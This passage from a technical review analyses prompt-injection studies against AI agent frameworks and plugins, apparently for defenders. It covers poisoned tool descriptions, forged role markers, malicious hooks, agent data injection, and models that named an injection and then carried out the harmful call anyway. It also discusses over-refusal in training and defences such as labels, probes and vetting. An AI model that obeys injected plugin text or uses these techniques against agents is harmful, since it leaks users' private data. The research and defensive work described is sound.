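Google ADK was the most vulnerable framework in the test by Chen and colleagues, where it ran only with Gemini 3 Pro. Here it ran with the same range of models as the other frameworks, and its vulnerability was at the low end of the main group. Gemini 3 Pro was not among the 18 models, so the two tests don't overlap exactly, but the results suggest that ADK's earlier vulnerability was due more to the model than to the framework.

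The models differed far more. Claude Fable 5 had the lowest rate, at 0.4%, and Amazon Nova Pro the highest, at 49.7%. GPT-5.5, which gave OpenClaw its best result in the earlier study, was sixth lowest at 12.4%. A company's newer models were not always safer. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.9% for Sonnet 5, but Mistral's rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for Mistral Large 3.

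Some of the resistance was clearly deliberate. Claude Opus 4.8 failed in 8 of 530 trials and explicitly refused in 223, citing the malicious description. But in 4 of Sonnet 5's 10 failures, the model described the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway.

Other low rates are harder to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3 27B scored 3.6% and 4.1%, but Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how often each model completed ordinary tasks without an attack. A model that is bad at calling tools would also score low, even if it did not resist the injected instructions. The scenarios also came from published attacks, so some models may have been trained on similar ones and might do worse against new ones. Fable 5's rate excludes trials in which the provider's content filter stopped the request before the model produced any output. Even if all of those trials had been successful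 attacks, its rate would be 13.5%.

### Why three frameworks stand apart

AG2, Pydantic AI and smolagents fall well outside the main group, each for a mechanical reason. None of them inspects the text of a tool's description.

In AG2, the part that carries out the model's requests rarely completed the outgoing call that the attacker wanted. The recording server received nothing from AG2 in 810 trials. Of AG2's 37 failures, 24 were reads of a planted file, and the other 13 were calls that contained the attacker's address but never reached it. The result was the same with all 18 models, so the cause was AG2's design. But the model still produced the malicious request, and a developer who connected tools to AG2 in another way could lose the protection. Without results for ordinary tasks, we also can't tell whether AG2 would have failed to complete outgoing calls that the user wanted.

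Pydantic AI's result comes from a rule about names. In 14 of the 45 scenarios, the malicious server offered a tool with the same name as an honest one. Pydantic AI refuses to load two tools with one name, so in 250 trials it stopped with an error before the model had seen anything. Shaikh and Montaruli counted those trials as resisted. Leaving them out gives the rate for trials in which the model received the attacker's text:

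123 ÷ (742 − 250) = 123 ÷ 492 = 25.0%

That is almost the same as the rate without a framework. The comparison is imperfect because the other frameworks' rates still include the 14 scenarios with duplicate names, and their rates on the remaining 31 could be higher or lower. But Pydantic AI's advantage clearly depends on the name rule. The rule is worth having because it prevents a new plugin from quietly replacing a trusted tool, but an attacker can avoid it by choosing an unused name.

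Pydantic AI may also be less unusual than it appears in the table. For five frameworks (LangChain, Google ADK, DSPy, LlamaIndex and smolagents), the researchers' own test program merged the two servers' tools and kept the malicious one when names clashed. They did this because the software connecting those frameworks to MCP would otherwise have failed or dropped one of the tools. In an ordinary installation, some of those attacks would therefore have failed too. At least in the scenarios with duplicate names, the finding that frameworks add no protection is partly a result of this choice.

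smolagents had the highest rate because of how it presents tools. Instead of the usual structured list of functions, it presents each tool as a piece of Python, with the description as a docstring (the explanatory note that programmers put inside a function), and the model writes code that calls it. The researchers think this gets around training that taught models to be wary of structured tool definitions. They did not test the idea by presenting the same tools both ways within smolagents. The merged tool lists can't be the whole explanation, because four frameworks in the main group had them as well.

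### The same model in finished assistants

All of these frameworks are tools for building assistants, and the researchers gave every model the same system prompt. OpenClaw and Claude Code are finished products with their own standing rules, memory and permission settings. The standing rules were among the most likely causes of OpenClaw's advantage with GPT-5.2, so a developer's framework without them could easily be no safer than a bare interface, even if a finished assistant is much safer.

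Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLAWSAFETY*, tested one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in three finished assistants. They built simulated workplaces in software, finance, healthcare, law and computer operations, each with dozens of files and several colleagues. In each of the benchmark's 120 cases, the attacker controls one channel, either a skill file, an e-mail or a web page. The assistant does ordinary work for about 45 of the conversation's 64 turns before it meets the malicious text. The user then asks for reports and drafts where private data could leak. The researchers ran every case three times and took the majority result.

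On average, skill injections succeeded 69.4% of the time, e-mail injections 60.5% and web injections 38.4%. These averages cover seven combinations of model and assistant, with Sonnet 4.6 counted three times. In OpenClaw alone, the averages across five models are 75.5%, 60.5% and 43.0%. In both sets of averages, the assistants most often followed instructions injected through skills, which they treat as part of their own procedures. This matches what Chen and colleagues found for skills and tool descriptions.

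The overall ASR for Sonnet 4.6 was 40.0% in OpenClaw, 45.8% in NemoClaw and 48.6% in Nanobot. Nanobot is a lightweight alternative to OpenClaw, and NemoClaw is Nvidia's version of OpenClaw with a sandbox around it. Wei and colleagues conclude from the 8.6-point range that safety belongs to the combination of model and framework. But 120 cases are too few to establish a difference of that size. If we treat the OpenClaw and Nanobot results as two independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

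√(0.400 × 0.600 ÷ 120 + 0.486 × 0.514 ÷ 120) ≈ 0.064

or 6.4 points. A rough 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about −4 to +21 points. Nanobot could be much more vulnerable than OpenClaw, or slightly less. Because both assistants faced the same cases, a case-by-case comparison might narrow the interval, but the published percentages don't allow one.

The real sample may also have been smaller than reported. With 40 cases per channel, each percentage must be a multiple of 2.5. The OpenClaw figures are, but Nanobot's 33.3% for web injections and NemoClaw's 58.3% and 20.8% are not. All the figures for those two assistants would fit 24 cases per channel, or 72 in total. Counting single runs instead of majority results would also produce such fractions, though the paper describes majority results. If Nanobot had 72 cases, the interval would widen to about −6 to +23. A smaller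 experiment on conversation length has a similar problem, with a rate of 77.5% for eight cases.

Wei and colleagues also report that the order was reversed in Nanobot, where e-mail injections succeeded more often (15 of 24 cases, or 62.5%) than skill injections (12 of 24, or 50.0%). The difference is only three cases, so the reversal could easily be chance.

NemoClaw's result is more informative. It adds limits on network traffic and file access to OpenClaw, yet Sonnet 4.6 did no better in it than in OpenClaw alone. The researchers' definition of a successful attack probably explains this. An attack counts if, for example, a private value ends up in an e-mail draft the user requested, and writing a draft requires no forbidden file or network address.

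Differences between models were again larger. Within OpenClaw, the rate was 40.0% for Sonnet 4.6 and 75.0% for GPT-5.1. Workplace details could matter as much. In eight cases from computer operations, Sonnet leaked all 40 planted values when the files named colleagues. When the researchers replaced the names with job titles, it leaked 19, apparently because it could no longer match the sender of a malicious e-mail to a colleague named in the files.

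In *Trojan Horse*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared finished assistants on a larger scale. They hid malicious code in 384 software projects and asked coding assistants to do ordinary work on them. The attacks came from projects rather than plugins, but the study suits this question because the researchers varied models and frameworks separately. With matched models and attacks, the average ASR was 52.0% in OpenAI's Codex, 51.5% in OpenClaw, 49.3% in DeepSeek's framework and 48.1% in Claude Code. Changing the framework around a fixed model moved the rate by at most 9.1 points, while changing the model inside a fixed framework moved it by 22 to 31 points. With Opus 4.8, the rate stayed between 27.6% and 29.4% in all four frameworks. OpenClaw showed no advantage similar to the one it had over the OpenAI SDK, and was about as vulnerable as Codex.

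### More refusals and more successful attacks

A framework can also affect attacks in a less obvious way, by making an assistant better at its job. In *AgentTrap*, Zhuang, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran models on 91 tasks with a malicious skill and 50 with a harmless one. The harmful step was part of the malicious skill's normal workflow, such as a helper script that did the requested job and also sent data elsewhere. Each model first worked as a plain agent, with a few basic tools and no surrounding product. Several then repeated the tasks inside a full framework.

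The researchers counted explicit refusals separately from trials in which the attack didn't happen. The last column below, calculated from their counts, gives successful attacks as a share of trials that ended in either a successful attack or an explicit refusal.

| Model | Setup | Attack succeeded | Refused or blocked | Neither | Attack share of clear outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Plain agent | 17 | 30 | 44 | 36% |
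| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 33 | 56 | 2 | 37% |
| Claude Haiku | Plain agent | 27 | 1 | 63 | 96% |
| Claude Haiku | Claude Code | 72 | 3 | 16 | 96% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Plain agent | 43 | 0 | 48 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Codex CLI | 64 | 2 | 25 | 97% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Plain agent | 55 | 0 | 36 | 100% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Codex CLI | 54 | 2 | 35 | 96% |

Moving Sonnet 4.6 into Claude Code nearly doubled both its refusals and the number of successful attacks, so either count alone would give a misleading picture of how well Claude Code protects the model. Both rose because Sonnet as a plain agent often finished without either carrying out the harmful step or refusing it, while in Claude Code it almost always did one or the other. Among the cases where it either complied or refused, it complied a little over a third of the time in both setups.

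The attack share hardly changed for the other models either. The framework raised the number of trials with a clear outcome from 28 to 75 for Haiku and from 43 to 66 for GPT-5.4-mini, but the number stayed almost the same for GPT-5.3 Codex, at 55 and 56. These results fit the idea that judgement comes from the model, while the framework can affect how much of the skill's workflow the assistant completes. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the trials with clear outcomes were not necessarily the same tasks in each setup. Haiku's plain run is especially weak evidence, since 56 of its 91 trials were inconclusive. Claude Code did reduce the opposite error, as Sonnet wrongly refused 5 of the 50 harmless tasks as a plain agent and none in Claude Code.

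Zhuang and colleagues call their benchmark diagnostic and make no causal claim. They replaced each framework's own system for running commands with the benchmark's tools, so the test covers a framework's instructions and workflow but not its native sandbox or permission prompts. They also ran two models in OpenClaw, but the results were unstable and they do not treat them as evidence about its defences. The rows for those two models also add up to 100 outcomes each, although there are only 91 tasks, which is another reason to set them aside.

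In a further test, the researchers gave Claude Code standing notes from an imaginary solo developer who wanted no confirmation questions, approved destructive commands in advance and disliked security advice. The effect was small, though they describe it as material. Refusals fell from 56 to 52, and successful attacks also fell, from 33 to 31.

### One attack, opposite results

Averages over all models can hide large effects on individual models that cancel out. Shaikh and Montaruli found that, with the model held fixed, the best and worst of the nine similar setups differed by a median of 10.2 points. Each combination of model and framework faced 45 scenarios, so 10 points is four or five scenarios. Some of that is chance, since about 6.5% of individual results changed when the researchers repeated the experiment. But for Llama 4 Maverick the difference was 36.5 points, or about 16 scenarios,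 which is probably too many to be due to chance. Because the frameworks' averages over all models are nearly equal, a framework that helps one model must do worse with others.

Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, show that the same model can catch an attack far more often in one framework than in another. They asked coding assistants to set up software projects whose documentation pointed to an untrusted source of packages. Opus 4.8 caught one such attack in all 10 runs in Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 runs on an identical project in GitHub's Copilot CLI. Sonnet 4.6 did better in Copilot CLI on a variant with a different web address, catching it in all 10 runs there and in none of the 10 runs in Claude Code.

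They attribute the first result to Claude Code's pause before each command, which gives the model time to act if it has detected something suspicious, and the second to Copilot CLI's system prompt, which led the model to treat an unfamiliar outside domain as suspicious. Both explanations are untested, because nobody removed the pause or the prompt to see whether the effect went away. The results are still hard to dismiss, because the model and the project were the same and the differences are far too large for chance.

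*HarnessSafe* (2026) also reports a large difference between frameworks. It tests attacks that leave something behind in an assistant's environment and take effect later. GPT-5.6-Sol received an overall safety score of 39.4 in Claude Code, with permission prompts switched off, and 62.3 in Codex CLI. Higher scores appear to be better, since the two models with attack success rates above 53% scored only about 23. The 23-point gap between Claude Code and Codex CLI is well above any difference Yang and colleagues found when they changed frameworks.

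Researchers interpret David Gringras's *Safety Under Scaffolding* differently. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) reports that the study found the framework explains only 0.5% of the variation in safety results, while Wei and colleagues cite it as evidence that frameworks change measured safety. Both descriptions can be accurate. If a framework helps against some attacks and hurts against others, it can explain little of the overall variation and still determine the outcome of particular attacks. An average over many attacks is therefore a poor guide to how a framework will handle the specific attack that someone choosing an assistant is worried about.

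### Checks that still work when the model is fooled

A framework demonstrably protects its user when its code refuses an action the model has requested. *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (Lazer, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this in LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw. All four ran the same small, older model, GPT-4o-mini, in twelve experiments, some of which were run both with and without an added check.

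In their test of prompt injection, the user asked for a summary of a report, and the attacker tried four wordings to make the assistant open a secret file as well. Three wordings failed in all four frameworks. The fourth, which presented the secret file as necessary for a complete summary, worked in LangChain, LangGraph and OpenClaw but not in AutoGen. The researchers don't credit AutoGen for this, because the experiment doesn't show whether the framework stopped the attack or the model reacted differently to a slightly different context. In another experiment, all four frameworks let the assistant read a secret file when the attacker asked it to combine several legitimate tools.

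The experiments with checks gave much more uniform results. In one, a message passed from one assistant to another contained a forged request to read a protected file. All four frameworks disclosed the file when there was no check on who had the right to make that request, and none did when the check was in place. A forged approval from a supposed reviewer also worked in every framework until the researchers required a separate authorisation record. All four frameworks refused file paths that led outside the permitted folder, three by checking the path and OpenClaw through its sandbox.

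In one LangChain trial, the model accepted a malicious instruction to run system commands, but the framework's approval step interrupted the commands before they reached the computer. In the other three frameworks, the model resisted the instruction, so their safety in that experiment depended on the model rather than the framework.

A framework has to check an action at the moment it happens. In another experiment, each framework approved a link to a harmless file, and the attacker redirected the link to a private file before the assistant opened it. All four frameworks relied on the earlier approval and read the private file. Many of the successful checks were code the researchers wrote or settings they switched on, so Lazer and colleagues attribute the protection to those configurations and refuse to rank the frameworks by security. A user who installs one of the frameworks with its default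 settings may have none of these checks.

When researchers in the same study planted false statements in a conversation, OpenClaw repeated them 66.9% of the time and AutoGen 92.8%. But OpenClaw answered only 61.3% of questions correctly when nothing had been planted, compared with 90.3% for AutoGen. OpenClaw's lower attack rate may therefore partly reflect a failure to use what the conversation contained, whether true or false, rather than resistance to the attack.

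For some attacks, the framework matters more than the model. Some plugins can register hooks, which are commands that the framework runs automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session. *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (2026) tested malicious hooks in seven frameworks with various models. In Codex CLI, OpenClaw and Claude Code, the attack success rate barely changed between models, even those from different companies, with a standard deviation of at most 2.5 points. The frameworks' ranking by attack success rate also stayed the same whichever model they ran. The paper attributes the differences between frameworks to how each one registers hooks, what it permits them to do and how well it isolates them. A model's ability to recognise malicious text helps little here, because the framework runs the command without any decision by the model.

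## Telling the model which text came from a plugin

Shaikh and Montaruli found that frameworks pass a tool's description to the model unchecked, so how far the description is trusted depends on the model alone. A framework can help by marking each piece of text with its source, and a developer can train the model to use the marks. Marking takes little effort and works with any plugin. It fails if an attacker can forge the marks or if they don't affect the model's behavior, and researchers found both problems in 2026.

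### Roles and markers

The most common mark is the message role. A framework sends the model a list of messages, each with a role such as system (standing rules), developer, user, assistant (the model's own earlier output) or tool (the result of a call). *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the main providers' interfaces. OpenAI and Google have a separate type for tool results, while Anthropic puts them in a special block inside a user message. All three turn the list into one sequence of tokens, with special tokens between the messages.

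A plugin can't produce those special tokens. If its text contains the characters that represent one, the software that splits text into tokens treats them as ordinary characters. As Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, this makes it easy in principle to tell who wrote a passage by finding the last special token before it and reading the role that follows. A network with only two layers could do this. But a large model may never learn the method, because in ordinary training it can predict the role almost as well from style. For example, short requests usually come from users, and structured data usually comes from tools.

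Roles are also coarse. The tool role covers both a weather service's forecast and a stranger's e-mail, and it normally doesn't cover tool descriptions. According to *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), the original design puts tool definitions in the system message, which has the highest rank. The weather plugin's extra sentence would then appear alongside the model's standing rules. This may partly explain why altered tool descriptions worked so much better than planted files in the tests by Chen and colleagues.

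A framework can add finer marks as ordinary text, such as delimiters before and after a passage. Delimiters are harder to forge if they include a random identifier that the framework generates at runtime, because a plugin's author can't write a convincing closing marker without knowing it. *Weighing the Envelope* describes two more elaborate methods: spotlighting, which wraps, marks or encodes outside text so that its origin stays visible throughout, and StruQ, which puts instructions and data in separate slots. StruQ works only if the model keeps the two separate, and *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) warns that a model not trained on the scheme may not. A trust label states both the source and what follows from it, for example that a passage comes from an unverified third party and so can't authorise any action.

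This is how a framework might label the context in the weather example:

| Text | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standing rules | System role | System role, with an added rule: text between plugin markers may explain how to use that plugin but can't authorise anything else |
| Description of `get_weather`, including the sentence about a private file | System role, next to the rules | Between markers with a random identifier, with a label naming the weather plugin as the source |
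| The question about New York | User role | User role |
| The forecast | Tool role | Tool role, between markers of the same kind |

The model still reads the extra sentence before the user's question. The labels identify the sentence's source, but the note about zip codes and the order to fetch a private file have the same label, so the model must work out that only the note is relevant to looking up the weather. If the description contains a fake closing marker followed by a fake user request, the model must also notice that the marker's identifier is missing or wrong.

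### Training a model to rank its sources

OpenAI researchers Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed training models to make these judgements. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, they compared the language models of the time to a computer that runs every program in kernel mode, with full access to the machine. Operating systems solve this problem by giving programs different privileges, and the researchers wanted models to follow the more privileged of two conflicting instructions. They trained GPT-3.5 on artificial conflicts between three privilege levels, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). Willison (2024) noted that the method doesn't make a model refuse every instruction in untrusted text. For plugins to be useful, the model has to tell whether a lower-level instruction supports the higher-level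 ones or works against them, and the training teaches it to consider this.

OpenAI has since added a developer level, so its order is now system, developer, user, tool. Guo and colleagues define the rule formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and Cᵢ the set of responses that satisfy the i-th role's instructions, starting from the highest role. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if this intersection is not empty, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

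Each role narrows the choice further, unless its instructions are incompatible with those above it, in which case the model ignores them.

Taken literally, this rule would not protect the weather user. An assistant can give a forecast and also send a private file to a stranger, so the plugin's instruction doesn't conflict with the user's. Under the rule, the model should follow both unless a higher-level rule forbids it. The rule also assumes that the plugin's instruction arrives at the tool level. An instruction in the system message would outrank the user's. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, is stricter. According to He and colleagues, it gives tool outputs no authority to issue instructions by default. This covers harmful instructions that don't conflict with any others, but the model then has to treat a legitimate note, such as the one about zip codes, as information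 it may choose to use.

IH-Challenge is OpenAI's more recent training set for the hierarchy. Each task has a high-priority instruction, such as never to reveal a certain PIN, and a gap for a lower-priority message. A second model fills the gap with an attack, tests it on the model in training, and revises it based on the result. A short program checks whether the response followed the high-priority instruction, and the model learns from the score. The researchers didn't use a language model as the judge because the model in training might learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. They also included harmless requests that look forbidden, so the model couldn't succeed by refusing everything. Without those requests, its average score on tests of over-refusal fell from 95% to 83%.

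They trained GPT-5-Mini this way, with these results:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance on OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test | 44% | 100% |
| Resistance on CyberSecEval 2, a public test | 88% | 91% |
| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Win rate in chat against OpenAI's older model o1 | 71% | 66% |

The 100% score is less impressive because that test uses a fixed set of attacks. In the human test, people refined their attacks over dozens of attempts and competed for a bounty, usually $510. They still succeeded on about one task in nine, though the tasks involved things like protecting a password rather than using plugins. When the researchers trained an attacking model against the improved GPT-5-Mini, the attacker's success rate gradually rose. OpenAI presents this kind of training as one of several layers of defence and calls robustness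 a hard, open problem.

Other evidence suggests that many models don't follow the ranking reliably even when nobody is attacking them. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models harmless instructions that contradicted each other, for example about how to capitalise the names of data fields. They kept the wording fixed, varied only the role, the label and the order, and scored almost 1.9 million replies. In tasks about which tool to call or where to write a file, every model followed an operator's policy less often when the policy came first in the system or developer message than when the same text came first in a labelled user message, by 6 to 49 percentage points. Order mattered too. When two conflicting lines shared a message, models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time, but when the lines were in separate messages, they followed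 the first 23% to 63% of the time.

Laddha and colleagues also gave each instruction a priority number and told the models to follow the one with the lowest number when instructions conflicted. Even with only two priority levels, every model followed this rule in less than 95% of usable replies. A framework therefore can't assume a model will respect a label just because the label is clear. The test doesn't measure resistance to attacks, though, since a model has no reason to be suspicious of an instruction about capital letters.

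### Software that puts text in the wrong role

Training a model to treat roles differently doesn't help if the software assigns the wrong roles. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examines 17 plugins that add a chatbot to a website, which more than 10,000 sites used. These plugins extend a website rather than an assistant, but they act as a framework because they assemble the context and send it to a commercial model.

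Eight of the plugins, used on about 8,000 sites, kept the conversation history in the visitor's browser and accepted whatever came back without checking it. A visitor could therefore add fake assistant messages and, in seven of the eight, fake system messages. Fifteen plugins could copy text from the website, including customer reviews, into the model's context. Only one put that text in the tool role, while seven put it in the system role. Among 100 online shops that used the most popular plugin, 13 had chatbots that could quote customer reviews, so a malicious reviewer could also have put text into those models' context.

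To measure the effect, Kaya and colleagues built a simulated shop for water bottles and planted a comment on a product page to make the chatbot search the web for a competitor's bottles and show the results to a customer who had asked about something else. They tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, ten times each. The totals below are for a weak system prompt, with and without tags around the copied text.

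| Where the software put the copied text | Successful attacks, no tags | Successful attacks, with tags |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of the system prompt | 44 of 110 | 43 of 110 |
| In a user message | 34 of 110 | 26 of 110 |
| In an assistant message | 17 of 110 | 20 of 110 |
| In a tool message | 14 of 110 | 10 of 110 |

Putting plugin text in the tool role instead of the system prompt cut successful attacks by about two-thirds, with no change to the model or the attacker's text. The tags had a smaller and less consistent effect. The role made a large difference for some models. The attack in the untagged comment succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 in nine of ten trials when the comment was in the system prompt, and in one of ten when it was in a tool message. It never succeeded in either place against Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller model. Kaya and colleagues suggest that stronger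 models are more vulnerable in the system prompt because they are better at following additional instructions there. These models date from 2024 or 2025, so the rates are out of date, but a newer model with stricter training on roles could lose even more protection when the software assigns the wrong role.

After the researchers reported the problem, the developer of the most popular plugin moved the conversation history to its own servers. The developer of another plugin added only a warning in the logs, saying that some customers' workflows depended on being able to change messages.

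### What labels achieve on their own

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested labels separately from other defences in *WebMCP-Phalanx*. WebMCP is a draft web standard that lets a page offer tools to an assistant in the browser. Any script on the page, including one from an advertising company, can register a tool, and the browser doesn't distinguish that script from the site's own. The researchers had the browser issue a credential for each tool and attach a trust label based on the tool's origin and behaviour.

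They then compared four levels of defence against instructions in a tool's description or in the content it returned. The first had no defence, and the second only labels. The third added fixed rules that stripped out text without interpreting it. The fourth used two agents. One had no access to tools and judged whether the text was malicious, and only text that passed went to the other agent, which could act. Every agent ran the same model. An attack succeeded if the assistant called the malicious tool and the attacker received the data.

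| Defence | Successful attacks through descriptions | Successful attacks through returned content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 of 80 | 42 of 80 |
| Labels only | 71 of 80 | 38 of 80 |
| Rule-based stripping | 25 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Judgement by separate agents | 0 of 80 | 2 of 80 |

Labels alone made no clear difference, since changes of two and four trials out of 80 could easily be chance. But the labels in this test were misleading. A malicious script received a valid credential as soon as it registered a tool, so its tool counted as trusted. The browser also assigned the label at registration, before the tool had returned any content. The result therefore shows that a label about a tool's origin doesn't indicate what the tool's text contains, but not how the model would have reacted to an accurate warning.

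Stripping the descriptions failed mainly because of tool names. With the description removed, an attack never succeeded if the tool's name was irrelevant to the task, but it succeeded 70% of the time if the name suggested an essential step. These attacks needed the assistant to call the malicious tool. The weather attack doesn't, so stripping the description would have stopped it. It would also have removed the note about zip codes.

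The separate agents did best and interfered little with the assistant's work. With this defence, the assistant completed 56 of 80 tasks while under attack through descriptions, compared with 61 of 80 with no attack and no defence, a difference that could be due to chance. The defence did much worse against an attacker who knew the judging agent's instructions and could see which attempts worked. That attacker got 15 of 16 malicious descriptions past it, typically after one rewrite, by moving the persuasive part into the tool's name.

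Labels can also expire too late. In another experiment, a tool on one page returned text containing an instruction to make a bank transfer. Removing the tool when the user moved to the next page lowered the attack's success rate only from 80% to 70%, because the text was still in the conversation. When the framework also withdrew trust from everything the tool had returned, the rate fell to zero.

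*Weighing the Envelope* shows that labels can have a large effect if they give the model instructions. One label required the model to inspect a tool's code before calling it, and to refuse to call it if it couldn't. With this label, the share of trials in which the model went along with a malicious tool fell from 90.6% to 9.4%. A meaningless label of the same length had almost no effect, and a short label that only asked the model to verify the tool's source was much weaker. But when the assistant's memory contained a false note that the user had already approved the tool, the model went along with the tool in 61.7% of trials, even with the inspection label. An order to inspect the code also would not help the weather user, because that plugin's code is harmless.

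### Forging the marks

An attacker who can't produce a real special token can still imitate one. Edelman and colleagues planted text in tool results that copied both the wording of a user's request and the formatting around a user's message. They compared how often models carried out the planted request and the same request from the real user. In AgentDojo's office tasks, Claude Opus 5 carried out 29.7% of planted requests and 28.6% of real ones, and GPT-5.4 carried out 47.8% and 49.8%, so both models treated the forgery much like a real request. Claude Opus 4.8 distinguished the two better, at 22.0% and 34.8%. The researchers let the attacker insert any characters, so a tool that filters its output would be harder to exploit.

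Models fall for such forgeries because they rely on unreliable cues. When Edelman and colleagues asked models whether a passage had come from a tool, misleading content fooled GPT-5.4 more often than fake formatting did. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever fooled by content but failed on formatting. After they trained Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading content, fake formatting in the model's own style still fooled it, and training against fake formatting gave no protection against misleading content. This may be why models that resist most ordinary injections can still fall for these forgeries.

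Edelman and colleagues propose a check that doesn't depend on the model's answer. The software that runs the model records the true role of every message. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, can estimate which role the model has attributed to each token. If the model is processing part of a tool result as though the user had written it, the software can raise an alarm. The probes separated forgeries from clean text almost perfectly, even though the researchers had trained them on conversations made of random tokens. According to Edelman and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report published with the model) describes a related use of probes to flag injected instructions. A role probe has a narrower purpose, and would miss the weather plugin's extra sentence because that sentence doesn't pretend to come from the user.

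Sometimes the framework itself mislabels where text came from. He et al. found that when one assistant delegates work to another, all six coding assistants they tested could pass on text from a tool result as a message from the user, which gave an attacker's instructions the user's authority.

### True source, false facts

Even a correct label can cover text that an attacker has partly written. An e-mail plugin returns both the sender's name, which the mail service supplies, and the body, where the sender can write anything. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) exploit this mixture in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. In agent data injection, the attacker writes text that the model mistakes for one of the trusted facts around it, such as a sender's name, the identifier of a button on a web page or the record of an earlier tool call. The text contains no instruction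 for the model to recognise and reject. The assistant continues the user's task using false information, and may, for example, follow a stranger's advice because it mistakes it for a colleague's.

In the researchers' tests of GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo, ordinary injected instructions succeeded in only 0.2% of trials without added defence, while agent data injection succeeded in 49.1%. A filter trained to detect injected instructions caught none of the 108 attacks. The attacker doesn't need to copy the data's format exactly, because a language model, unlike a conventional program, often accepts punctuation that only resembles the correct punctuation.

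Random identifiers help here too. Choi and colleagues added a random suffix to the names of trusted fields and told the model to trust only fields with the right suffix. On simple questions about structured data, this cut the attack success rate from 31–43% to at most 3%. In the full AgentDojo test, the rate fell only to 28.7%, while utility stayed high, at 83.3% compared with 86.5%. Most of the remaining attacks added a false item to a list that the assistant processed as a whole, such as a fake payment in a list of transactions to be totalled. The model included the item even though its fields lacked the suffix. Removing all suspicious punctuation also blocked most attacks on structured data, but it damaged web addresses and file paths that the assistant needed to read. The only defence that stopped every attack enforced the labels in code instead of relying on the model to respect them.

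The Hacker News reported in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack, and that Choi knew of no released or planned fix. OpenAI's Atlas browser already resisted the version that misdirects clicks, because it gives page elements random identifiers instead of consecutive numbers.

Frameworks need finer labels than one per plugin. The label "from the mail plugin" applies to both the sender's name and the message body, but only the name is trustworthy. Someone who knows the plugin's data format has to specify which fields outsiders can write to, and the plugin's author is usually best placed to do it.

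### Why skills are a hard case

A skill consists of instructions, so it stops working if the framework marks it as data and the model treats it that way. But if the framework gives the skill the user's authority, any malicious line in it has that authority too. This dilemma may help explain why skills were the most effective channel on average in the tests by Wei and colleagues.

In current frameworks, how a text is loaded often determines how much authority it has. He et al. point out that the same text counts as tool output if the assistant opens it with a file-reading tool, but as a user-level or system-level instruction if the framework inserts it. A skill can arrive by both routes, because the framework inserts its description but the assistant may open its linked files with an ordinary tool. A model that gave tool output no authority would then follow the skill's description but ignore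 instructions in those linked files. If developers train the model to make an exception for skill files, anyone who can change one of those files can use the exception to give the model instructions.

Frameworks could give skills a separate rank, below the user and above tool results. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies* already uses five levels. But a rank only settles conflicts, and a harmful line in a skill may not conflict with anything. No rank would block the line in Schmotz and colleagues' presentation skill that uploads backups to a central server, because the user has given no instructions about backups.

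A more useful label would limit the subjects on which the model follows the skill. It could tell the model to follow the skill on how to edit presentations, but not to treat it as permission to send documents anywhere. That would block both a thief's upload and a company's genuine backup until the company, which is entitled to make that decision, authorised the upload in its own system prompt. The model would still have to recognise that a "backup" means sending the document elsewhere.

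## Checking a plugin's publisher and text before admitting it

Source labels take effect only after a plugin's text reaches the model. A framework or marketplace can also examine the plugin beforehand and refuse to admit it. A thorough examination has seven steps, and passing any one of them doesn't prove that the plugin is safe. The last column shows how the malicious weather plugin could still pass.

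| Step | What a pass establishes | How the weather plugin could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Establish the publisher | A known person or organisation answers for the plugin | The known publisher is dishonest, or someone has stolen the account |
| Verify the signature | The holder of a particular key approved these exact files | The publisher signed the extra sentence along with everything else |
| Match the package to its source | The package came from the public code | The sentence is in the public code too |
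| Reject name collisions | The plugin doesn't replace a tool the user already has | `get_weather` is a new name on this computer |
| Scan the text | The text contains no pattern known to the scanner | The author words the instruction differently |
| Compare declared with actual abilities | The plugin's code does no more than it declares | The harmful actions use another server's tools |
| Assign a trust level | The framework treats similar results alike | An earlier step gave the wrong result |

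### Publisher, signature and source

A web address may be all that identifies a plugin's publisher. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that OX Security, which sells security products, found no marketplace vetting across 15,465 indexed MCP servers. Some servers were on expired domains, which a stranger could register and use to send assistants new tool descriptions. Others ran through consumer tunnels, services that make a program on a private computer reachable from the internet, so their addresses reveal little about who runs them.

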